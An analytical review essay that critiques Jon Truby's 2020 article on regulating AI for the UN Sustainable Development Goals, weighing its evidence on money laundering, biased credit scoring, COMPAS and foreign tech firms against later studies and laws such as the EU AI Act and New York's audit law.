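# Jon Truby's "Governing Artificial Intelligence to Benefit the UN Sustainable Development Goals" (2020)

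## The article's argument and the expert assessment behind it

*Governing Artificial Intelligence to Benefit the UN Sustainable Development Goals* (2020) is an article by Jon Truby, a legal scholar then at the Centre for Law & Development in Qatar University's College of Law. The journal *Sustainable Development* published it online on 26 February 2020 and later in volume 28, issue 4, pages 946 to 959. The Qatar National Research Fund funded the work. Truby had previously written on financial technology, money-laundering controls and Bitcoin's energy use, and most of the article's examples come from finance. He argues that unregulated AI endangers the UN's development goals, above all in poorer countries, and that states should pass binding rules before serious harm occurs. One of those rules would require AI to benefit the goals.

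The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 aims, from ending poverty to protecting life in the oceans, that the UN's member states adopted in 2015 to achieve by 2030. They are divided into 169 narrower targets, such as target 8.10 on access to banking, insurance and financial services. Progress is poor. Of the 139 targets with trend data, 36 percent are on track or making moderate progress, 49 percent are advancing too slowly and 15 percent have slipped below their 2015 level, according to the UN's *With fewer than five years to 2030, a decisive final push* (July 2026). The United States also now actively opposes the framework, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026). This weakens Truby's case, which relies partly on commitments that states have already made.

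For the content of the rules Truby turns to the OECD (2019), an intergovernmental economic organisation, whose council adopted a Recommendation on AI in May 2019. It contains five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD's AI principles are not legally binding, as *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* notes. The OECD updated them in 2024, and 47 jurisdictions now endorse them, according to its *Evolving with innovation*. Truby wants national legislatures to turn them into law, and cares most about the first principle because it mentions sustainable development.

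A black box is a system that makes decisions for reasons its users and the people affected cannot follow. Algorithmic auditing means checking an automated system's inputs and outputs for bias, harm or rule violations. Such an audit can reveal that a lending model rejects too many women, even if nobody understands how the model works. But it cannot establish that the model is explainable, which the third OECD principle would require.

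### The steps of the argument

Truby begins with "passive adoption", in which companies and public bodies have adopted AI so quickly that society never had the chance to decide whether it wanted the technology. Researchers also have no agreed method for assessing AI's lasting effects on people. The practical question is therefore what to do about systems that already make decisions.

Truby then turns to the suppliers, focusing on "Big Tech", meaning the largest technology companies, such as Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple. The article lists their troubles with regulators over competition, data protection, state aid and tax. Its main example is Cambridge Analytica, a data-mining company that gained unauthorised access through Facebook to personal information on more than 87 million users. Truby concludes that Big Tech has proved "beyond doubt" that it cannot be trusted to regulate itself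 or to keep to voluntary standards. If so, guidelines from engineering bodies and the OECD will be inadequate unless the law compels companies to follow them.

Truby also predicts that, without regulation, AI will cause some grave harm, the public will be outraged, and lawmakers will respond with "knee-jerk" legislation that severely restricts the technology. People would then suffer the harm and also lose AI's benefits. Careful rules made early could prevent both, so Truby presents regulation as a way to protect innovation. He adds that the rules must not be so burdensome that developers stop investing.

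### How well the premises hold

Truby draws more from the record of violations than it supports. The privacy cases are the most relevant to AI, because the same companies build AI systems from personal data, and a firm's past mishandling of such data is a good reason to watch what it does next. Tax planning and market dominance are much weaker evidence about whether a credit model will be fair. The state aid case hardly belongs on the list, because according to the newspaper headline in Truby's notes, it was Ireland that broke the state aid laws, though Apple had to pay €13 billion.

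A more awkward problem is that most of these cases concern binding law. They show companies breaking rules that already carried penalties, which supports better inspection and enforcement at least as much as it supports replacing voluntary standards with compulsory ones. To justify that replacement, Truby needs an example of a company that accepted a voluntary AI standard and then ignored it, but gives none. The proposal for continual audits partly addresses this problem, because it adds a way to detect violations.

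A later finding also casts doubt on one of the article's factual claims. Truby writes that the Cambridge Analytica data was used to manipulate voters in both the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election. In October 2020 the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, reported that the company had taken no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. This doesn't change the fact that users' privacy was breached, which is what matters for the argument about trust.

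The backlash premise is even weaker. Truby writes in the introduction that a grave harm "may be inevitable", but in the conclusion treats both the harm and the crackdown as inevitable, without citing a precedent from another technology. Truby's own examples even count against the premise. They include sentencing software that rated Black people as more likely to reoffend, and Truby concedes that such harms have gone "relatively unnoticed". Truby could answer that none of them was grave enough to cause a crackdown. That may be true, but the article never specifies how grave a harm would have to be, so no number of years without a crackdown could count against the prediction.

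The one authority Truby quotes on the cost of over-regulation is a law review note by Kowert, *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (2017), which contains the sentence "Losing such a valuable asset would be devastating". Kowert was writing about something else, namely when an injured person can win damages from a software developer for negligence. American courts often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if

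B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Kowert imagines a developer who pleads that the only sure way to prevent misuse is to abandon learning software altogether, which would make B enormous. The sentence about the valuable asset belongs to that imagined defence, and Kowert's verdict is that the argument "is unlikely to work". Kowert does fear that liability could force AI companies to close, so the two authors share a general worry. But the threat in Kowert's note comes from lawsuits, and the passage gives no support to a forecast about legislators.

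Truby's approach to ordinary risks is milder than the precautionary principle, a term the article never uses; its words are "pre-emptive" and "proactive". The principle usually holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against a serious threat, and stricter forms make developers prove safety before release. Truby relies partly on harms that had already happened, accepts that regulation will not eliminate every risk, and considers outright restrictions only for some uses, such as lethal autonomous weapons. The SDG-benefit requirement, however, goes further than most versions of the principle. It would oblige developers to design every system with a clear benefit to the goals, so a harmless but useless product would fail.

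### Method and citations

Truby makes a legal argument from selected examples. The article presents no new data, and Truby acknowledges that it does not attempt to cover risks and benefits comprehensively. Such examples can show that a kind of harm is possible, and sometimes that it has occurred, but not how common it is or whether the benefits outweigh it. The conclusion's remark that "All of the evidence points toward this" therefore goes too far. The article comes closest to original research when it states that none of the professional certificate syllabi Truby reviewed for coders included training in equality or the SDGs. However, the accompanying note links to the AAPC's Certified Professional Coder credential, which is for people who code medical bills, not for programmers.

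In the early-view copy of the article, which has pages numbered 1 to 14, several other references point to the wrong source. The article credits three of Kowert's passages to a paper by Lior on AI liability, and a fourth to work by Dahdal on Qatari finance. It cites the Merriam-Webster dictionary for the OECD Recommendation. Another note cites page 752 of a *Financial Times* story about technology companies in Africa, but 752 is the last page of the *Science* article by Taddeo and Floridi that Truby is discussing there. These errors look like an accident of reference software or typesetting. Anyone quoting from this copy should go to the original sources, and should check the paginated issue before assuming that the final version has the same errors.

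### Developing countries and the count of targets

Truby expects developing countries to suffer the most damage. Data and profits flow from them to companies in rich countries, and those companies may test immature products on people in developing countries. Weak data protection or corrupt officials could also let criminals obtain the software meant to catch them. Truby adds that developing countries may have to regulate AI themselves if nobody else does. A press release about the article makes a stronger claim, that developing countries often relax their AI rules to attract investment. In the article, Truby makes that point about countries in general, qualifies it with "seemingly", and names no country.

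Truby cites a single study for the claim that the risk is greater in the developing world, and takes the article's overall numbers on AI and the SDGs from the same study. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues examined whether published evidence showed AI helping or hindering each of the 169 targets. They used expert elicitation, which draws conclusions from the structured judgement of specialists. The specialists were the study's own ten authors, academics from engineering, the natural sciences and the social sciences. For each goal, one or more of them searched the literature, and others sometimes added to the findings. A reviewer who had taken no part in the first analysis then challenged the result until they agreed. A single published study was enough to record a link, though most targets had several.

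Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues found that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets (79 percent) and could hinder 59 (35 percent), so at least 24 targets must appear on both lists. For example, satellite images can help agencies find poor areas, which supports target 1.1 on extreme poverty, but automation may work against it by raising the qualifications needed for jobs. Truby instead gives totals of 128 and 58, which match the preprint (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2019), although Truby's reference list cites the published paper. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

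The quality of the evidence matters more. Vinuesa and colleagues graded each reference and gave it a weight:

| Type of evidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sophisticated data and tools, results that generalise | 1 |
| Data on the issue, limited generality | 0.75 |
| Anecdotal or qualitative | 0.5 |
| Theoretical or speculative | 0.25 |

The assessment then weighted each target by its best reference for benefit and its best reference for harm. The share of targets that AI could help fell from 79 to 71 percent, and the share it could harm fell from 35 to 23 percent. Dividing the new shares by the old gives an average weight of about 0.90 for benefits and 0.66 for harms, so the best available source for a typical harm was somewhere between an anecdote and a data study of limited reach. For poverty, the harmful share dropped by 43 percentage points. Truby's argument depends on the harms, for which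 the assessment has weaker evidence than for the benefits.

Vinuesa and colleagues' own caveats complicate that reading. The literature may understate harm, because researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good news and harmful effects may take years of study to appear. The evidence for benefits is also limited, since a significant fraction of the favourable studies came from laboratories, small datasets or prototypes. The search found only a handful of cases from countries without strong AI research, which is a serious gap for Truby's purposes. Vinuesa and colleagues voice "substantial concern" that AI could widen inequality between countries, but these cases gave them little basis for measuring it.

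According to a table in the preprint, Vinuesa, from a mechanics department, assessed the poverty goal with one reviewer. Leite, from a robotics division, also worked with one reviewer to assess the goal on peace, justice and institutions, under which Truby discusses money laundering. None of the ten authors lists a law or economics department. The preprint includes Bitcoin, which is not AI, among its examples of computing's energy use, and cites an earlier paper by Truby for it.

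The study only partly supports Truby on regulation. Its authors call legislation on transparency and accountability imperative, yet they want "regulatory insight" to come before oversight, because policy made without understanding is likely to be "ineffective at best and counterproductive at worst". This objection to haste applies to Truby's contrast between crude late rules and careful early ones, because early rulemakers know less and can also write crude rules. Goh and Vinuesa (2021), in *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals*, later argued that rules should address concrete applications of AI rather than the technology in general, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement on all AI.

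Counting targets cannot measure how large an effect is. A prototype that spots oil spills and a system that changes the incomes of millions would each add one to the total. The weights do not help, because they measure the quality of the evidence, so a trivial effect with excellent documentation scores 1. The count also does not show who gains. *AI for the Sustainable Development Goals* argues for studying who owns AI, who has access to it and what they use it for, including its indirect effects.

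Newer reviews fill some of these gaps and expose others. For *Artificial intelligence in sustainable development research*, Gohr, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) read 792 articles drawn from the most cited work on each goal. They found seven reviews on AI and poverty but no empirical study applying AI to it. Few of the articles combined advanced AI with real expertise in sustainability, and they often used the language of the SDGs as rhetoric. The sample may miss recent studies because highly cited work tends to be older, but five years after Truby's article, the literature was still weakest on poverty, the goal that matters most to poor countries. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) criticizes the earlier mappings, including Vinuesa's, for not separating AI systems that predict from those that generate content or act on their own, and for asking only whether AI *could* help.

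Palliyil, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, collected 342 uses of AI from 131 studies and rated each use's effect on a goal from −3 to +3. The average was slightly positive, at 1.02. Peace, justice and institutions came out slightly negative, at −0.21, based on 14 uses that included misinformation and deceptive chatbots. For 64 percent of the uses, the underlying studies gave no information about impact. One researcher assigned each available score based on how a paper described the effect, and colleagues then discussed it, so the scores reflect how strongly the papers were worded rather than measured changes in people's lives. The review also covers only AI that individuals choose to use. It therefore excludes banks' lending models and enforcement agencies' anti-money-laundering software, which take up most of Truby's article.

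## Evidence from cases of money laundering, lending and foreign-owned technology firms

Truby supports the general argument with three cases, each linking AI to one of the goals. Two concern finance, and the third concerns foreign technology companies in poorer countries.

### Money laundering and SDG 16

Goal 16, on peace, justice and institutions, includes targets to reduce illicit financial flows (16.4) and corruption (16.5). Enforcement agencies use software that learns from past data to flag possible money laundering, which human investigators then review. Truby worries that a program good at spotting laundering would also be good at finding weaknesses in a bank's defences. A criminal group that obtained the program could use it to disguise its own transactions. Truby thinks corruption and weak data protection make this more likely in developing countries.

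The reasoning is plausible, but Truby cites no case in which criminals stole, copied or bought such a program. The closest evidence is a 2016 experiment in which a program learned to manipulate a market for profit, but the experiment involved neither money laundering nor a stolen detector. Truby also plays down the threat, arguing that a criminal copy would lack the agencies' data, would be hard to improve and would eventually become traceable.

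The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025) describes several crimes that national authorities reported. In one, criminals used deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people's faces or voices, to stage a video conference and persuade a firm's chief financial officer to transfer 25 million US dollars. In another, fraudsters promoted shares in a fraudulent company through a fake news broadcast with imitations of well-known presenters. They then moved the money through cryptocurrency wallets, using more deepfakes to pass the identity checks. AML Intelligence (2026), a trade publication, reports that a FATF study of July 2026 found misuse of AI "growing at scale" in crypto-related crime.

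The FATF comes closer to Truby's scenario when it discusses potential risks rather than reported cases. It notes in a footnote that criminals have a strong incentive to target the predictive models that banks use against fraud and laundering. It also imagines launderers training models on ordinary customers' transactions to make illicit payments look like wages or trade. It then describes four scenarios, several of them "drawn from real-world cases", but does not identify which. None of the four involves a stolen detection program.

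Truby proposes to restrict officers' access to enforcement software and to add a failsafe that takes it offline during a hack. Neither measure would have stopped any of the frauds in the reported cases, because the criminals used general tools to deceive people and get past identity checks. According to the FATF, anyone with a smartphone can now make a convincing deepfake within minutes.

The FATF gives Truby more support on developing countries. It expects criminals to use AI to search for weakly regulated jurisdictions, and it notes that countries with limited regulatory capacity are less likely to make rules for AI. However, its cases are anonymous and come without totals, so they cannot show where such crime is most common. In one successful defence, a bank asked a suspicious company for photographs of its premises and used software to find that the background closely matched a counterfeit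 document from another high-risk customer.

### Lending and SDG 8

Goal 8, on economic growth and decent work, includes targets for access to financial services (8.10) and finance for small businesses (8.3). When Truby wrote, 1.7 billion adults had no account. Automated lending could reach some of them, because a lender can assess mobile phone data from applicants who have no credit history and live hours from a bank. But a model trained on prejudiced decisions may repeat them, which would keep excluding people whom banks already neglect.

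The number of adults without an account has since fallen to 1.3 billion, according to the World Bank's *Mobile Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025), which presents its Global Findex survey. Nearly 80 percent of adults now have an account, up from 50 percent in 2011. In low- and middle-income countries, the share of women with an account rose from 37 to 73 percent between 2011 and 2024. These large gains don't measure the effect of AI, because a mobile-money account can work without machine learning. People who have an account may also still be unable to get a loan.

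Truby suggests that a lending system might cause harm by rating people of a certain race, gender or political view as less likely to repay, and writes that there are "multiple examples of this happening". The examples that follow come from US bail and sentencing. The main one is ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending.

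ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. It counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk". The table gives results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* for the Black and white defendants among the 7,214 people in its error analysis. The first row is calculated from the counts ProPublica published.

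| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the second and third rows, which show that the program's mistakes hurt Black defendants and favoured white ones. Critics instead compared defendants with similar scores. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed the data and found that Black and white defendants had similar rearrest rates at each risk level. The rates were 29 percent for white and 35 percent for Black defendants at low risk, and 73 and 75 percent at high risk. They also objected that ProPublica had tested the scales on people awaiting trial,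 although they were meant for people on probation or parole. Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, complained in its *Response to ProPublica* that ProPublica had ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending.

Both sides can be right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a score cannot meet all of these fairness criteria at once when the groups reoffend at different rates. The reason is an identity that follows from the definitions:

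FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and FPR, FNR and PPV are the second, third and fourth rows of the table. If a score had the same PPV (61 percent) and the same FNR (37.4 percent) for both groups, its FPR at the reoffending rates in the table would still be about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica found would therefore remain even if a higher-risk label were equally reliable for both groups.

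The software may still be unfair. The data record arrests, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the difference in p is partly due to discrimination. Truby makes this point about flawed police data. The rates of reoffending also need some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in ProPublica's two-year datasets.

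Lenders also cannot satisfy every kind of fairness at once when groups default at different rates, so someone has to decide which kind to give up. In Truby's only credit case, a public body made such a decision.

AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how the Finnish lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit in July 2015 to a man buying building materials online. The lender never looked at his income. The man had no record of missed payments, so an outside scoring service rated him on his gender, age, mother tongue and place of residence, according to how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have received the loan if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language.

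Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice in decision 216/2017. It issued the decision on 21 March 2018, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). The tribunal found discrimination on several grounds and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The company did not appeal.

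Truby first reports that the tribunal found "automated statistical-based decision-making" on credit to be discrimination, which is too broad, and only then gives the narrower ground. By AlgorithmWatch's account, a lender may still calculate such a score but may not refuse someone solely because of group statistics. The case also fits Truby's theory less well than it first appears, because the system awarded points from population figures, so an investigator could identify the reasons without opening a black box, and because it penalised men and speakers of the majority language. The case does prove that an automated credit system discriminated against a real applicant, which the COMPAS case cannot do.

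Finland is a rich country, and Truby's article offers no measured case of biased lending in a developing one. Smith (2025) partly fills this gap in *The Gendered Algorithm*, which draws on interviews with 25 managers, data scientists and investors at companies that use phone data and machine learning to lend in low- and middle-income countries. The interviewees reported that fewer women than men got loans and that women got smaller amounts, even though women repaid more reliably. The developers had mostly taken a "gender blind" approach and believed this made their models objective.

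A model can disadvantage women even without data on gender. Women in these countries are more likely to lack a phone, for example, and the lenders prefer steady jobs and stable cash flow, which will count against women wherever fewer of them have either. Smith argues that women's better repayment suggests that lenders are turning away good customers. The inference is reasonable, but the repayment gap doesn't prove it, since smaller loans are easier to repay and the women who apply may be unusually careful borrowers. The interviews also provide no loan records for comparing men and women with similar finances.

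*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of digital loans in Nigeria, in which some applicants were approved regardless of their credit score. After an average of three months, approval had substantially raised subjective well-being. The researchers could rule out large short-term effects, good or bad, on income, spending, resilience and women's economic empowerment. People rejected by a biased model may therefore lose some well-being, but they probably wouldn't lose much income over three months. Effects on a growing business could take longer to appear.

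*Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2024) studied a loan in Malawi with a base interest rate of 10 percent for 15 days, or about 243 percent a year without compounding. Most borrowers did not know the terms, repaid late and incurred substantial late fees. Using a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff, the study found no evidence that access to these small loans harmed people's own sense of well-being. As in Nigeria, the study measured the effects of the loans and did not test whether a scoring model treats groups fairly.

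Evidence from Kenya gives more reason for concern about debt. According to *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), an ethnographic study of credit scoring there, 32 percent of adults borrow from mobile-money providers, and default rates on digital loans have reached 40 percent. Lenders have responded by relying more on algorithmic scoring and new kinds of data. The study also mentions a project that launched phone-based credit in an East African country that lacked suitable training data, using data from another country in the region instead. This is close to the use of immature technology that Truby fears, although using another country's data doesn't by itself show that the scores were unfair.

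Expensive loans that borrowers don't understand are therefore better documented in these countries than the exclusion of minorities, which was Truby's main concern. Smith's interviews provide the best support for that concern, but they are about women.

### Foreign-owned firms and SDG 10

Goal 10 concerns inequality. Its targets include raising the incomes of the poorest 40 percent of each country's people faster than the national average (10.1) and ensuring equal opportunity (10.3). Truby worries that data and profits flow to companies in rich countries, which he expects to invest the money in better AI and so extend their lead. One example is Jumia, an online retailer known as the "Amazon of Africa", which critics describe as no longer African-owned. The other is Uber, which creates freelance work but takes customers from local taxi companies.

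The evidence for both is thin. Truby's source for the criticism of Jumia is a *Financial Times* piece headlined "Complaints that Jumia is not African ring hollow", so its author apparently disagreed with the critics. Truby gives no figures for either company's profits, what it pays drivers or sellers, or the data it sends abroad.

Jumia and Uber are also doubtful examples of an effect of AI. Without AI, foreign shareholders would still own Jumia, and Uber would still take a share of each fare. Profits go abroad because the capital came from abroad, which Truby concedes is "a feature of the global economy". AI may help a platform grow, for example by matching drivers with passengers more efficiently, but to show that AI widened inequality, Truby would need to separate its contribution from the effects of foreign capital and of the platform itself.

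Another difficulty is that target 10.1 concerns inequality within a country, whereas profit flows affect inequality between countries. One can fall while the other rises. If new Uber drivers are poorer than the taxi owners who lose business to them, Uber could raise the incomes of the poorest 40 percent while sending its profits to California. Customers who switch to Uber also benefit, since they would be unlikely to leave their taxi company for a service they found worse. Whether drivers gain depends on how their earnings after fuel and commission compare with those from their previous work. Truby recognises the new jobs and the appeal to consumers but doesn't weigh them against the losses.

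Phone-based lenders would have made a better example. Branch has more than 4 million users and Tala more than 6 million, and the two California-based companies have lent 3.3 billion US dollars between them, according to Smith. Machine learning is central to their business because it lets them assess people without a credit record. If they send home large profits from Kenya or India, AI will have contributed to that flow more directly than it did at Jumia. But the 3.3 billion is money lent to customers, and it doesn't show how much profit the companies sent home.

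There are also more general reasons to expect AI's gains to be uneven. AI needs a lot of energy, computing power and expertise, and the chapter *AI for Good and the SDGs* warns that these requirements can worsen existing inequalities. That warning concerns who can build AI, and people may still benefit from systems built elsewhere, as borrowers in Kenya may, while the skilled jobs stay abroad. The United Nations University's *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Save the SDGs on Its Own* says AI can provide legal and financial services to underserved communities, but argues that governments must build institutions that can guide the technology. If so, the countries with the weakest institutions would have the most trouble securing the benefits.

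### Frequency and prevention

Even the Finnish case, which establishes that a harm occurred, does not show how common such harm is. In a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman said that, "as far as we know", other creditors used similar scoring. An estimate would require the records of many applicants, including those who were turned down. ProPublica was able to do something similar for one Florida county because the state has strong open-records laws. Smith found no research on bias among the people whom phone-based lending models reject in poorer countries.

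The cases provide even less evidence about whether regulation would have prevented the harm. Finland already had a Non-Discrimination Act when Svea Ekonomi refused the loan, and the law worked only after the applicant complained. The tribunal ruled two years and eight months after the refusal. Truby could fairly reply that compulsory audits would have found the problem sooner, since anyone who examined the scoring rules would have seen that they awarded points for gender and language.

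Hidden disadvantages are harder to remove. In *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019) studied consumer credit and concluded that banning the use of gender does not necessarily benefit women. This matches the reports from Smith's lenders, whose models already ignored gender. A rule like the Finnish one would have little effect on these lenders, because they judge applicants on their own phone data rather than on group statistics alone.

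The experiment in Malawi shows why a remedy needs testing before it becomes law. Borrowers did not understand their loans, so researchers tested a short financial literacy course delivered by automated phone call, with a sample of 26,467, according to J-PAL's *Digital Credit Literacy Campaign in Malawi*. The calls improved people's knowledge of the loans but also made them want to borrow more, and the overall risk of default rose.

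## The proposed rules and the record of similar laws

When Truby made his eight main recommendations in 2020, few countries had any law on AI, so he had little experience to draw on. The EU, New York City and several developing countries have since passed laws that resemble parts of what he proposed.

| Recommendation | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|
| 1. Make the OECD AI Principles binding | National legislatures |
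| 2. Require AI to have a clear benefit to the SDGs | Legislatures, developers and auditors |
| 3. Audit algorithms continually | Enforcement bodies |
| 4. Explain automated decisions and let people and courts review them | Companies and public bodies that use AI, and the courts |
| 5. Control access to anti-money-laundering software and build in a shutdown | Enforcement agencies and their suppliers |
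| 6. Certify programmers and train them about bias | Professional and university accreditors, and companies that outsource coding |
| 7. Restrict the import and use of non-compliant AI | National regulators |
| 8. Set common standards | The UN and its member states |

### Binding rules for credit scoring

Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most attempts to govern AI still consist of ethics guidelines and recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems address many of the same concerns as the OECD's principles, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security. *Annex III* of the Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

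Those requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before that deadline, moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. The European Commission explains that companies need the standards to know what to do, and authorities need them to know what to check. Systems already on the market when the rules start will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an old scoring model for years. It is not yet known whether the Act makes lending fairer.

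The delay is awkward for Truby's argument because the EU legislated early, roughly as he recommends, and imposed duties that companies did not yet know how to fulfil. But the Act's long lead time let legislators correct the timetable before any lender had to comply.

The same regulation offers some evidence on Truby's prediction of a backlash. In response to "nudification" apps, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. The ban is narrow, so a company with reasonable and adequate safeguards does not break it just because its general image generator could be misused in this way. In this case, a serious harm led to a specific prohibition rather than a general crackdown, and the same law relaxed several other rules.

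Some developing countries have passed AI laws too. Peru passed a law in 2023 to promote AI for economic and social development and issued detailed regulations in 2025. Vietnam's AI law, which sorts systems by risk, took effect in March 2026. These laws suggest that poorer countries will not necessarily wait for richer ones to act, but it is too early to tell whether enforcement works.

### Explanations and human review

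Truby wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) "may be interpreted" to require some human oversight of automated decisions. EU judges have since settled part of that question in two cases about credit scores.

The first concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to banks. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), producing such a score counts as an automated decision if banks give it a determining role in granting credit. The GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, with exceptions, and the Court left a German court to decide whether an exception applied. Without the ruling, a scoring company might avoid the prohibition by arguing that it only supplies a number and that the bank makes the decision.

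The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. A suitable explanation might tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs both sides' interests.

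That standard would have worked well in the Finnish credit case, where the applicant would have received the loan if he had been a woman. It also partly answers the black box objection, because a company can sometimes show how changing the inputs would alter the output of a model that nobody fully understands. But an explanation to one person does not show how the system treats a whole group. The Austrian customer also had to go back to court after winning a final judgment, which few people refused a small phone loan in Malawi or Kenya could afford to do.

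Human review is harder to define. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive entitles applicants to request it when a lender assesses them automatically. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives the starting date as 20 November 2026, so there is no record to judge yet. The main risk is that an employee will approve whatever the software recommends. Truby also cites an engineering body's recommendation that courts be able to review every decision by a state authority, but this would not help someone rejected by a private lender.

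### What an audit can find

Consider an invented lending app that approves 60 percent of applicants from group A and 42 percent from group B. An auditor can divide the lower rate by the higher one:

0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, so this result deserves investigation. If each group had 1,000 applicants, the app would need to approve 60 more people from group B to reach 0.80.

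The ratio does not explain the gap. Suppose the app approves only people who would repay, and 70 percent of applicants in each group would. It then approves 86 percent of the good borrowers in group A but only 60 percent of those in group B, which is clearly unfair. If instead only 49 percent of applicants in group B would repay, the app approves 86 percent of the good borrowers in both groups, yet the ratio is still 0.70.

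To distinguish these situations, the auditor has to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which a lender's ordinary records cannot show. The lender could find out by approving some applicants regardless of their scores, as in the Nigerian loan trial, but it would have to accept the resulting losses.

Truby recommends a toolkit that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's banking regulator, published with the accounting firm PwC in 2019. One of its tools compares outcomes for advantaged and disadvantaged groups, much like the calculation above. Another adjusts the cutoff scores to minimize the disparity. In the invented example, it would probably lower the cutoff for group B. Two applicants with the same score could then receive different decisions because of their groups, which anti-discrimination law may forbid.

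Auditors also need to know who belongs to which group. The European Union now lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, if other data would not suffice and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. This removes one obstacle to auditing but does not require companies outside the high-risk class to look for bias.

The best evidence about compulsory audits comes from hiring. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use certain automated tools to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. Enforcement began in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits cover only race and gender. The law does not require an employer with an impact ratio of 0.70 to change anything, although the employer may face a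 claim under ordinary discrimination law. The fine for a first violation is at most $500.

For *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover them because it applies only when a tool plays the predominant role in a decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that an employer can stay outside the law by leaving that role to human managers. Employers can therefore use human review, Truby's fourth recommendation, to avoid the audits in his third.

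Official enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the city's own agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's statement, reprinted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency had particular trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

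New York asked for a narrow calculation, let employers judge whether the law covered them, and did little checking, so its experience does not show that auditing itself fails. Truby's proposal would give enforcement bodies a larger role and have systems audited continually. That should catch more problems, but it would also require many more inspectors.

### The SDG-benefit requirement

Suppose the same lending app serves 200,000 people who have no bank account and sends $5 million in profit abroad each year. The new customers count towards target 8.10, on access to financial services. Truby would count the profits against target 10.1, but an auditor would first have to work out whether they affect inequality within the country.

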